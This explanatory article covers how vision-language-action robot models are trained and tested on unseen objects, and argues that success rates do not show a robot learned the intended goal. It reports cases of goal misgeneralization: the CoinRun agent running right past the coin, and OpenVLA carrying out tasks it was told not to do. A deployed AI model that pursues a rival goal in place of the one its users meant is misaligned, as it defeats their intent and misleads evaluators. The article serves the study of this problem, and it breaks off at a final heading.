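# Why success on unseen objects does not establish that a robot learned the intended goal

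## How instruction-following robots are trained and scored

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that controls a robot. It takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cutting board into the sink", and outputs motor commands. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, a network trained on web data to answer questions about pictures, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "vision-language-action model" and described a robot that picked up drinks cans and snacks in an office kitchen. By July 2026, Google DeepMind had a VLA that could make a humanoid robot walk to a table, pick up a watering can and put it in a bin on a low shelf (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, 2026).

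Developers often test VLAs on unseen objects, meaning objects or whole categories of objects that never appear in the robot recordings. If a robot that has never handled a chew toy picks one up when told to, they count that as generalization. How much this success shows depends on the robot's training data and on what the testers counted as success.

### Learning from demonstrations

Most VLAs learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task, usually by remote control, while a computer records the camera images, the joint positions and the person's commands. Someone then labels the recording with an instruction. Brohan and colleagues used recordings gathered from 13 robots over 17 months. Each label had a verb for the skill ("pick", "open", "place into") and one or more nouns for the objects ("7up can", "drawer", "napkin").

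In training, the network receives one moment of a recording together with its label, and has to predict what the person did next. The training program adjusts the network's weights so that the recorded action becomes more probable. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, write the objective as

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(a,\,o,\,\ell)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_t,\ell)\big]$$

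Here $D$ is the set of demonstrations, $o_t$ is what the robot senses at time $t$ (images and joint positions), $\ell$ is the instruction, $a_{t:t+H}$ is the next short run of actions, and $\pi_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$. The quantity goes up when the network's predictions match the demonstrator's movements. It has no term for whether the cutting board ended up in the sink or for what the person giving the instruction wanted.

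An alternative to imitation is to let the robot practise and reward it for finishing tasks. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) chose imitation for their simulated robots in *LIBERO* because learning is hard when the only reward comes at the end of a task.

### What a pretrained vision-language model adds

Robot recordings are slow to make, and an office kitchen contains a limited range of objects. Web data covers far more. Most of RT-2's web data came from a collection of about 10 billion image-text pairs in 109 languages, from which its developers kept the 10% where image and text matched best. A network trained on this data can connect the words "egg separator" with the right object even though no robot in the recordings ever touched one. So "unseen" means only that the object was absent from the robot recordings, and the pretraining data may well include many pictures of the same thing.

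Brohan and colleagues found that training on web data did not teach RT-2 physical skills beyond those in the robot recordings. It did poorly at wiping with a towel, folding a towel, and grasping an object by its handle.

A vision-language model may also lose some of its earlier knowledge when developers train it further on robot data alone. Brohan and colleagues therefore kept the web data in the training mixture, a practice usually called co-training (they call it co-fine-tuning). They sampled the robot recordings more heavily, so they made up about half of the mixture for one version of RT-2 and about two thirds for the other.

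Black and colleagues took co-training much further. They wanted a mobile robot that could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never entered. They had about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing housework in about 100 homes, but these recordings supplied only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from fixed robot arms in other homes, various robots in laboratories, written labels for the steps within a task, and web data that trained the network to caption pictures, answer questions about them, or locate objects in them.

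### One control step

RT-2 shows how a network made for text can move an arm. At each step, the control program sends the network the current camera image and a fixed-format question about what action the robot should take to carry out the instruction. The network outputs eight whole numbers. The first is a command for ending the episode, which the network should give once the task is complete. The next three set the change in the gripper's position, the three after that set the change in its rotation, and the last sets how far the gripper extends.

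Movement is continuous, but a language model outputs separate symbols. RT-2 therefore divides the range of each movement value into 256 equal bins and outputs the number of a bin. One example from the paper is "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255". The 128 stands for almost no movement along the first axis if the ranges are centred on zero, and the 255 puts the gripper at one end of its range. One of the two vision-language models that the team used already had a separate symbol for every integer up to 1,000. For the other, the team overwrote the 256 least-used symbols with bin numbers. While the robot is running, the program allows only valid action symbols as output.

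The arm makes its small movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle starts again with the same instruction. The largest version of RT-2, with 55 billion parameters, ran one to three cycles a second, and a version with 5 billion ran about five. Picking up a can takes a series of such predictions. In the standard format, none of them includes a statement of the robot's goal, so an observer can only infer it from the movements. The string above comes from a variant that does include such a statement, a short plan in plain words (to pick up a chocolate bar) between the instruction ("I'm hungry") and the numbers. The string alone does not show whether such a plan governs the movements that follow.

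Later models keep the loop and change what goes into it or comes out of it.

- **π0**, from the company Physical Intelligence, does without the number strings. As *π0* (2024) explains, it uses flow matching, a method that starts from random values and refines them in several passes, to produce continuous movements. It outputs a whole run of future actions at once, known as an action chunk.
- **OpenVLA-OFT** is a 7-billion-parameter model, OpenVLA, with a faster recipe for its final training. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, had it output 8 actions at a time in simulation and 25 on a real two-armed robot.
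- **π0.5** is Black and colleagues' household robot model. From the images and the overall instruction ("put away the dishes") it first writes a subtask ("pick up the plate"), and it then predicts actions from the images and the subtask, without further reference to the overall instruction. It issues 50 commands a second, and one chunk covers about a second.
- **π0.7** accepts much more than an instruction. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, added labels for speed and quality to the prompt, and generated pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. The labels make it possible to train on clumsy and failed episodes as well as good ones, since at run time the developers can request the highest quality and no mistakes.
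- **Gemini Robotics** is Google DeepMind's family of robot models. In the 2026 version, according to Parada, a VLA produces the movements while a separate reasoning model plans the steps, talks to people and keeps track of progress.

### Fine-tuning on a small set of tasks

Even after this training, a VLA often does badly on a new robot or a new job. Developers then fine-tune it by continuing its training on demonstrations of the tasks they care about. Fine-tuning takes far less data than pretraining. OpenVLA's robot pretraining used a million episodes. Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each of four sets of simulated tasks, using about 500 demonstrations per set. For their real robot, they used 20 demonstrations of folding a pair of shorts and 300 of putting a named vegetable into a pot. Google DeepMind's smaller on-device model typically adapts to a new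 two-armed robot with fewer than 200 examples.

Companies still deploy VLAs this way. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), which announced a fine-tuning service in October, describes the same cycle at multiple customers. Developers record people doing the job, fine-tune a model on those recordings and run it on the robot, and its mistakes guide the next round of recording. The customers' tasks ranged from loading a dump truck to deburring machine parts. The need for this stage seems to be shrinking. Ai and colleagues ran π0.7 without any task-specific training, and it performed about as well as specialist versions of its predecessor at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes.

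Many of the robots in published tests finished their training on a few hundred recordings from a handful of scenes. This last stage can teach a robot to associate a scene strongly with one task, whatever its network learned earlier about language.

### Seen and unseen splits

Testers normally divide their trials into a seen part and an unseen part. For RT-2, the seen part had more than 200 tasks whose instructions also occurred in training, but the testers varied object placement, robot position and time of day. The unseen part had more than 280 tasks with new objects, backgrounds or surroundings, and each of these three categories had easier and harder cases. The easier unseen objects included a banana and a pear, while the harder ones included a chew toy, a wrist watch and the egg separator.

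The unseen-object instructions all take the form "pick X" or "move X near Y". The robot recordings contained plenty of examples of both with other nouns, so these instructions use new nouns in familiar kinds of task.

Black and colleagues also score new objects from familiar categories, such as a cup the robot has never encountered, separately from objects whose categories are missing from the robot data. Their examples of missing categories were a funnel, a pill bottle, a grill lighter, an ordinary lighter and a pair of safety goggles.

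### Success, progress and choosing the right object

Researchers most often score each trial as a success or a failure, depending on whether the robot completed the task. They average these scores over many trials to get a success rate, and the success rate on a generalization test is the main result that a paper or company reports.

If a long task is scored only as success or failure, a robot that clears three dishes out of four gets zero, the same as one that never moved. Black and colleagues therefore award points for partial progress. In one of their tasks, four dishes lie near a sink, and the robot earns one point for each dish it picks up and another for each dish it places in the sink, for a maximum of eight. A robot that puts two dishes in the sink and leaves the other two untouched scores four points, or 50%. A robot that picks up all four and drops them on the floor also scores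 50%, so the same score can describe quite different behaviour.

Success and progress scores also don't reliably separate robots that went for the wrong object from those that went for the right one but fumbled the grasp. The fumble is an execution failure, meaning that the robot was pursuing the right outcome but lacked the motor skill to reach it. To separate the two cases, some researchers also score the choice of object alone. Black and colleagues call their measure the language following rate. They set out five objects, told the robot to move one of them, and placed that one farther away than the rest, so that a robot unable to interpret the instruction should choose correctly only about one time in five. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure, the grounding rate, which is the share of episodes in which the gripper touches the object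 named in the instruction, whether or not the robot completes the task.

### The LIBERO benchmark

Comparing robots across laboratories is difficult because their physical setups differ. Many researchers therefore report results on LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks for a robot arm. Liu and colleagues originally built it to study how a robot that learns tasks one after another carries knowledge from old tasks to new ones. They recorded 50 human demonstrations for every task.

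The simulator scores each episode against the task's list of conditions, and the episode ends in success when all of them hold. For "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it", the conditions are that the top drawer is open and the bowl is inside it. The score does not depend on how the arm achieved this.

VLA researchers mostly use four LIBERO suites of ten tasks each. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot always has to put one of two identical bowls on a plate, and the instruction identifies the bowl by its location. In LIBERO-Object, the object to pick up changes from task to task. LIBERO-Long consists of longer, more varied jobs. Kim and colleagues ran 50 episodes of each task, or 500 per suite, and OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1% on average. They tested saved copies of the model at intervals during training and reported the best result, which may inflate the figure slightly. The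 test tasks are also the ones in the demonstrations, as Fang and colleagues point out, so in the terms used above this is a score on seen tasks.

Most layouts in these suites come with only one instruction, so a network trained on them can usually identify the task from the arrangement of the objects alone. In the remaining suite, LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks use the same objects in the same starting positions and differ only in what the robot has to achieve. The opening picture therefore doesn't identify the task, and a network that ignored the instruction could only guess.

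## Recognising a new object and pursuing the intended goal

When the scene does not reveal the task, as in LIBERO-Goal, the robot has to use the instruction. To follow "put the mango in the bowl", it has to work out which object "mango" refers to and put that object in the bowl, even if the scene contains something more familiar to pick up. If the robot's recordings contain no mangoes, both steps go beyond its training. Pretraining helps a great deal with the first step but much less with the second.

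### Two kinds of transfer

Semantic transfer means using knowledge from pretraining to connect a new word or a new object with the right thing in the scene. A robot shows semantic transfer if it draws a box around the mango when someone asks where the mango is. It also shows semantic transfer if it reaches for the mango, provided it does so because of the word "mango".

Goal transfer means continuing to pursue the intended goal in new situations, including those where a rival goal would lead to different behaviour. The intended goal is the outcome the person giving the instruction meant the robot to bring about. A rival goal is a different goal or rule that would produce the same behaviour in training. Suppose every training scene contained one piece of fruit and one bowl. "Put the named object in the bowl" and "put the fruit in the bowl" would then call for the same movements, so the second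 is a rival of the first. With two fruits on the table, a robot following the second could put the wrong one in the bowl.

Let $G(\ell,s)$ be the set of outcomes that the speaker would accept for instruction $\ell$ in scene $s$, and let $G'(\ell,s)$ be the set that satisfies a rival goal. In training, the same behaviour satisfies both. A robot shows goal transfer over a set $N$ of new situations if two conditions hold. For every pair $(\ell,s)$ in $N$, the robot works towards an outcome in $G(\ell,s)$ as far as its motor skill allows, and $N$ includes pairs for which $G$ and $G'$ require different behaviour. Goal transfer is therefore relative to a set of situations and at least one rival goal. For example, a robot may show it relative to the rival "put the fruit in the bowl" but not relative to "put whatever lies nearest the gripper in the bowl". Because the first condition allows for limited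 motor skill, failures of execution do not count against goal transfer.

### From the word to the finished task

Carrying out the mango instruction takes at least five steps.

1. The robot links the word "mango" to the fruit on the table. Web data supplies this step.
2. It selects the mango over the apple and the sponge. For this, the link between word and fruit has to control the gripper, and whether it does depends largely on the robot recordings. If the choice of object never hinged on the instruction there, training put no pressure on the network to let the word decide.
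3. It grasps, lifts, carries and releases the mango. These skills come from the recordings too. A mango is about the size and shape of things the robot has probably handled, so an old grasp may do.
4. It judges the result. A pretrained vision-language model can often tell from a picture whether a mango is in a bowl. Whether this has any effect on the next movement depends on the robot data, for instance on whether the demonstrators ever fumbled and tried again.
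5. It stops. RT-2 learned when to end an episode from recordings that people had ended.

Tests often leave the last two steps unexamined. A LIBERO episode ends as soon as the robot succeeds, so a robot that would have lifted the object straight out again still counts as successful. According to *Foundations of human spatial problem solving*, goals differ from rules most in how the result is judged. An error under a rule is a failure to produce the prescribed response, whatever the outcome, while an error under a goal is a failure to reach the desired end state, and detecting it leads to a correction. If a robot opens its gripper above the bowl, the mango bounces out, and the robot returns to its starting pose, it has made no error under the rule "carry, release, return".

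Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, scored some of these steps separately. (They are a different team from the one that introduced the grounding rate.) They built 50 simulated tasks around BridgeV2, a large set of robot recordings, and tested several models, including a version of π0 that they had fine-tuned on those recordings. One score records whether the gripper came close to the right object at any moment, another whether it grasped the object, and a third whether the robot completed the task. They ran 24 set-ups of each task, three times each. For the fine-tuned π0, some of the results in per cent were:

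| Kind of task | Came close to the right object | Grasped it | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 99.0 | 77.8 | 47.6 |
| Unseen object to move | 93.8 | 64.2 | 49.3 |
| Unseen place to put it | 100 | 66.1 | 24.4 |
| Instruction needs common sense | 89.5 | 45.4 | 26.4 |
| Same, with distracting objects | 38.9 | 17.2 | 10.6 |

The team calls the first score "intention" and concludes that these models have good intentions but execute them badly. The gap between reaching for the object and completing the task is real, and it shows how much of a low success rate can come from poor motor skill. But a high score in the first three rows doesn't establish intention, because those scenes contain only the object to move and the place to put it. A robot with the rule "reach for the thing that isn't the destination" would get full marks. When the scene contained other plausible objects,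 such as an orange beside a box of orange juice, the score fell to 38.9%. Harder recognition may explain some of that fall, but the robot did worst when it needed the words of the instruction to choose the right object.

### Four kinds of robot

Recognising the object and pursuing the goal can each succeed or fail, which gives four cases.

| | Pursues the intended goal | Does not pursue the intended goal |
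|---|---|---|
| **Recognises the mango** | The robot picks the mango out from several fruits and puts it in the bowl. If someone moves the bowl halfway through, the arm follows. | The robot points to the mango correctly when asked, but puts the apple in the bowl, as it did in training. |
| **Does not recognise the mango** | The robot mistakes a papaya for the mango and puts it in the bowl. When someone shows it which fruit is the mango, it puts that one in. | The robot has no link for the word "mango" and puts the apple in the bowl. Showing it the mango changes nothing. |

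A single episode rarely shows whether a robot failed to recognise an object or pursued a different goal. If it puts an apple in the bowl instead of the mango, it may have mistaken the apple for the mango, or it may have identified the mango correctly and taken the apple anyway. Philosophers face the same difficulty in explaining people's behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that many philosophers who treat beliefs and desires as dispositions to behave hold that neither can be specified without the other. For example, whether someone takes an umbrella depends on whether they think it will rain and whether they mind getting wet.

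A tester can separate recognition from the goal by showing the robot which fruit is the mango and seeing what it does next. A robot that aims for the mango should change its behaviour in response to this correction. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, regard this kind of flexibility as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. Their example is a runner who wants to avoid injury and starts to stretch after learning that stretching matters for this.

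Fang and colleagues, who introduced the grounding rate, held recognition fixed by another method. In familiar simulated scenes, they gave instructions about objects that had previously been in the background. Averaged over three models, the gripper touched the named object in 39.0% of episodes. When they removed the object the robot had handled in training and kept the instruction the same, the rate rose to 64.4%. The word and the named object had not changed, so an inability to connect the two cannot explain many of the earlier failures. With one fewer object, a random reach is also more likely to hit the right one, which may account for some of the rise.

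### The CoinRun experiment

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced the standard example of a capable system that pursues the wrong goal. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so a player cannot succeed by memorising one route. The team used reinforcement learning, which is training by practice and reward, to train a neural network on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the episode.

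In the test, the team placed the coin at a random accessible spot. The network still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Moving right had earned the same reward in training as getting the coin, and it seems to have been easier to learn.

The team then trained further networks with the coin at random positions in some share of the levels. When just 2% of the levels had a randomly placed coin, the failure became much rarer, and larger shares reduced it further. They also worked out how often a player would hit an invisible coin by accident. Even the network trained only with coins at the far right hit the coin more often than this, so the coin seems to have influenced its behaviour somewhat.

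The network might have learned to move right, or it might have learned to head for the wall. To test this, the team made the wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the network reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The team also examined the critic, a second part of the system that estimates how much reward lies ahead and guides the training of the part that chooses the moves. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the wall was permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before it, but the network kept running past it. The two parts of the system had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

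Other games gave similar results. A network that had learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze later chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 runs. The designers' intended goal is unclear in this case, since the training reward fits both "find yellow things" and "find lines". In another game, a network was rewarded only for opening chests, each of which used up one key. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. When tested on levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

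The comparison with robots is imperfect because the CoinRun network learned to see and act from scratch, on one game. Its designers could not test whether it recognised the coin by asking it to point at one. It may never have learned to pick out a coin away from the wall, in which case its failure is partly one of recognition. A VLA starts with a network that can already identify coins and mangoes, so poor recognition is a less likely explanation if it ignores the named object.

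### Wrong goal or lost ability

Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization occurs when a system gets a low reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward from the one its designers used. They call the designers' reward the intended objective and the other the behavioural objective. In a capability failure, by contrast, the character dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues consider the wrong goal potentially more dangerous because a competent system can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad results, beyond the accidents that an incompetent system causes.

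The words "appears to optimise" carry much of the weight in this definition. To make them precise, the team borrowed a method from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. It compares two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what the system did:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R)\qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

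The first formula sums, over all candidate rewards $R$, the probability of the trajectory if the system were pursuing $R$, and the second does the same for "devices" $d$, fixed rules from observation to action. The weights $\eta$ are the prior plausibility of each reward or device. A case counts as goal misgeneralization if the reward in the new environment is low and the agent explanation predicts the behaviour better on average than the device explanation.

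Langosco and colleagues tested this method on scripted paths through a 20-by-20 grid. One set of paths led reliably to the place where the goal used to be. Another imitated a system that had memorised a single route and wandered at random when off it. The method calculated a 0.9999 probability that the first set came from an agent, and 0.07 for the second. For a real robot, the calculation quickly becomes intractable, and it is hard to say beforehand which goals should count as plausible.

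The definition of goal misgeneralization refers to low reward, but a robot that learned by imitation never had a reward. For such a robot, the criterion can instead be that it fails to bring about the outcome the speaker meant. Goal misgeneralization is then a failure in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

Later work on reducing the problem has mostly stayed with games and small simulated worlds. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) returned to a maze from the 2022 experiments, in which a mouse learns to find cheese that always lies near the top right corner. They had the language model GPT-4 Turbo compare runs in which the cheese lay elsewhere, and used its preferences as the reward in the last third of training. They had varied the cheese's position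 during training within regions of ten different sizes, and the method helped for seven of them. It did not help when the cheese had always been in a single spot. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training an agent to minimise its worst shortfall from the best achievable score. In theory this rules out goal misgeneralization, whereas training for the best average score does not. In grid-world experiments, existing methods of this type were more robust but did not always find the ideal solution.

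### Do imitation policies have goals?

There is a serious objection to the assumption that a robot policy has a goal that could be wrong. Training by imitation uses a loss function with no term for the outcome, and it produces a mapping from pictures and words to movements. One could describe that mapping as a set of habits, such as reaching when there is fruit on the table and moving to the bowl when there is fruit in the gripper. On this view, a robot that puts the apple in the bowl has not pursued the wrong goal, because it has no goal, only habits that were triggered in a scene where they were no use.

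Psychologists have long made the same distinction in animals. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, recalls two criteria that Heyes and Dickinson set for a goal-directed action. The animal must show that it knows how its behaviour leads to the outcome and that it wants the outcome. The usual test is to make the outcome less desirable. In an early experiment described in *Investigating habits*, animals learned to work for a reward, for instance by pressing a lever. The experimenter then paired the reward with a drug that caused nausea, and later let the animals respond again without any reward. Those with moderate training responded less, which suggests that they had been working for the reward, because a habit would have persisted. Researchers still use the test. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training pressed a lever less after 45 minutes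 of free access to the flavour they had been earning.

*Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026) reports a test close to this one on OpenVLA, a robot model, fine-tuned on the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks. Given prohibitions such as "do not put the bowl on the stove", OpenVLA carried out the forbidden task in 95 of 120 runs (79%) and stalled in the other 25. With plain instructions, it completed 78% of its tasks. The prohibition made no detectable difference to which task it carried out.

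Srivastava and Aqlan describe such behaviour as goal misgeneralization, but by the psychologists' standard it looks more like habit. However, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) point out in *The evaluation of devaluation* that, in experiments on people, the test wrongly classes goal-directed actions as habits if the devaluation is too weak. None of OpenVLA's ten fine-tuning instructions contained a negation, so "not" may never have conveyed that the outcome was unwanted. The word had no visible influence on the choice of task, although a simple classifier that read the network's internal activity could distinguish "not" from harmless extra words with perfect accuracy in an early layer and 76% accuracy in a late one, where guessing gives 50%.

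### Goals as dispositions

The objection is much weaker if a robot's "goal" means the outcome it tends to bring about as circumstances vary, rather than a wish or an inner plan. On this dispositional reading, a robot has the goal of getting the mango into the bowl if it tends to get it there from different starting positions, around different obstacles and after a nudge, using whatever movements each case requires. This definition does not depend on whether the robot has feelings or on how its network works inside.

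*What does it mean to be an agent?* treats a goal as a stable end state that a process tends towards and can sustain by compensating for disturbances. *On Having a Goal* observes that someone who wants to walk to the city centre can take several routes, and that a person can also talk about walking there and not go. Similarly, a robot that writes out a plan before it moves can fail to act on it.

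A system that only reacts to its input can still have a goal. Orseau and colleagues discuss AlphaGo, a program whose policy network can play the board game Go at a high level without looking ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is short and predicts its play. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description, "heat when it's cold", is about as simple as the goal, "keep the room near the set temperature".

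On this reading, the CoinRun network had the goal of moving right, because it did so even past obstacles it had never met. In one unchanging scene, OpenVLA usually carried out whichever of ten tasks the instruction named, so its behaviour was not simply a habit triggered by the scene. It carried out the named task at much the same rate when the instruction forbade it. The disposition that fits both results is roughly "carry out the task whose name appears in the instruction". That is a rival goal in the sense defined above, because it produces the same behaviour as "do what the instruction asks" on every instruction used in fine-tuning.

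MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned a related idea into a number. They started from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Their measure takes a candidate goal, written as a utility function $U$, and asks how much better it predicts the system's decisions than chance does:

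$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{D}\Big(\log \pi'(D\mid \text{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\text{dom}(D)|}\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy under study, $D$ runs over its decisions, $\text{Pa}_D$ is the information available at each decision, and $|\text{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. The set $\Pi_U$ contains one or more model policies for every level of success at $U$, each as random as that level allows, so imperfect pursuit of a goal still counts as goal-directed. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right and heads towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model policy assigns the mouse's choices an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for chance, which gives a score of 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69.

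The same arithmetic applies to a robot that chooses between a mango and an apple. Suppose the instruction names each fruit half the time and the robot always takes the apple. It scores 0.69 for the goal "apple in the bowl" and 0 for "named fruit in the bowl". If the instruction names the apple every time, it scores 0.69 for both goals. The measure therefore depends on the situations in which it is applied. MacDermott and colleagues leave for future work the problem of separating true goals from spurious ones that predict behaviour well only in some situations.

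### What the dispositional reading leaves out

Some philosophers doubt that goal-directedness is an objective property that can be measured. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask how one could tell whether a mouse is seeking this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. There is always a more detailed goal that fits the same behaviour. They conclude that measures of goal-directedness show how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, attribute a similar position to Dennett.

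This is a good argument against claiming to know a robot's one true goal, but a much weaker one against comparing two possible goals. When the named fruit and the usual fruit are both on the table, any observer can check which one the robot takes, without a complete list of possible goals. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves recommend watching how behaviour unfolds in simulation under varying constraints, which is close to what the dispositional reading requires.

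Bourrat and Barron raise a different doubt in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (2026). They count something as a candidate for having goals only if it can maintain its own existence and reproduce in its normal environment. The test is meant for living things, and a robot arm would plainly fail it. But they treat the usefulness of explaining behaviour by goals as a separate question, and they accept that such explanations can be useful for systems that merely act as if they had goals, which is all the dispositional reading requires. They also warn that these explanations can omit critical details, and this applies to robots too.

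Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than the absence of a goal. They also note that a system could behave as its designers wish because doing so serves some other goal. In that case, the difference would appear only in circumstances that a tester might never create. In their experiment, a language model steered through a grid to a marked square. When they added a key that opened nothing, the model still reached the square in almost every run, but it picked up the key on the way in 17% of them, which a success rate alone would not have shown.

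The reading also does not cover how a goal combines with other goals and with new requests, which Abel and Ho treat as one of the two key properties of goals. For example, someone who can run a marathon and can avoid injury can set out to do both at once. OpenVLA has done poorly here. Srivastava and Aqlan tested it in 24 runs with new combinations of familiar elements, and in five of them it carried out a similar task from training, such as putting the bowl on the stove when the instruction named the cream cheese.

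Arghal and colleagues want to supplement behaviour with evidence from inside the network, and some such evidence now exists for robots. Srivastava and Aqlan added a fixed pattern to OpenVLA's activity at the position of the instruction words, early in the network. In 12 of 18 runs, the robot then carried out a different task from the one it had been told to do. An internal state therefore helps determine which task the robot carries out, and "bundle of habits" is too crude a description of OpenVLA. It is less clear whether that state represents an outcome. The team also used the network's internal activity to detect when the robot was failing to follow a changed instruction, but a classifier that saw only the camera image and the words did about as well.

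## Why a success can fail to tell two goals apart

A robot that puts an unfamiliar mango in the bowl on request may be pursuing the intended goal or a different goal that leads to the same movements. Its success therefore does not show which goal it learned.

1. The recordings on which a robot trains fit more than one goal.
2. A test episode can favour one goal over another only if the two goals call for different behaviour in it.
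3. Many tests with unseen objects contain few such episodes.
4. Success on those tests therefore does little to show that the robot pursues the intended goal and not a rival.

A distinguishing episode is one in which the intended goal and a given rival goal require different behaviour. The same episode can distinguish the intended goal from one rival but not from another. Suppose a robot trained mostly on apples is asked for a mango, with both fruits on the table and the mango nearer. This tests whether the robot learned "take the usual fruit", which would lead it to take the apple, but not whether it learned "take the nearest fruit", which would also lead it to take the mango.

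### Why training leaves several goals open

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out what an agent is after from how it behaves. The answer takes the form of a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much remains open in the best possible case, where the observer knows the agent's policy perfectly and also knows how the environment works. The agent in their model gets a bonus for randomness, so it takes every action now and then, and better actions more often. They proved that for any function $v$ over states, the reward

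$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\bar\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

makes the observed policy $\bar\pi$ optimal. Here $\lambda$ is the size of the bonus, $\gamma$ is the weight the agent gives to the future, and $T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. The function $v$ is the long-run value of being in each state, and the agent's behaviour places no constraint on it. In a grid with 100 squares and four actions, the reward has 400 unknown values. The policy supplies 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each square must add up to one, and so 100 values remain free.

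More data of the same kind would not show which goal the robot learned. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues examined several sources of data, including expert demonstrations, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). They point out that several reward functions often fit even an infinite amount of data equally well. A later paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), sorts reward functions into groups whose members cannot be told apart using a given source of data.

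These results concern an observer inferring a goal, but they also matter for training. If a set of demonstrations fits several goals, networks that pursue any one of them can get the same training score. This ambiguity can remain even when every label is correct. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent trained on such labels, which may learn to predict either the correct label or the label that the human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, but they differ on adversarial code outside the training distribution.

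### What a success is worth as evidence

Suppose that a robot with the intended goal completes 90% of its episodes, and that one episode in ten is distinguishing. A robot with the rival goal and the same motor skill fails every distinguishing episode and completes 90% of the others, so it scores 81%. Someone comparing the two scores would probably conclude that the second robot was a little clumsier. If the second robot had better motor skill and completed all of the other episodes, it would also score 90%.

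Bayes' rule shows how much each episode contributes. Let $G$ be the hypothesis that the robot pursues the intended goal, $G'$ the hypothesis that it pursues the rival, and $x_i$ the outcome of episode $i$. If the episodes are independent, then

$$\frac{P(G\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(G'\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}=\frac{P(G)}{P(G')}\times\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i\mid G)}{P(x_i\mid G')}$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds before the test. Each episode multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the episode's outcome under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

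Suppose a robot with the intended goal succeeds with probability 0.9 in every episode. A robot with the rival goal succeeds with probability 0.9 in ordinary episodes and 0.1 in distinguishing ones, where it may still do the right thing by accident. One success in a distinguishing episode multiplies the odds in favor of the intended goal by 9, and four successes multiply them by 9⁴, or 6,561. A success in an ordinary episode multiplies them by 0.9/0.9, which is 1, so even forty ordinary successes leave the odds unchanged.

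An average success rate does not show this difference. Suppose a test has 40 episodes, four of which distinguish the two goals, and the robot succeeds in 36. The results favour the intended goal by 6,561 to 1 if all four failures came in the other episodes, but favour the rival by the same ratio if they came in the four distinguishing ones. The success rate is 90% either way. A reader who knows only the total can conclude little, because 36 successes are only about four times as probable under the intended goal as under the rival.

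An ordinary success is still evidence that the robot can grasp objects of the shape tested and that it doesn't freeze when it meets something new.

### The unfamiliar-object rule

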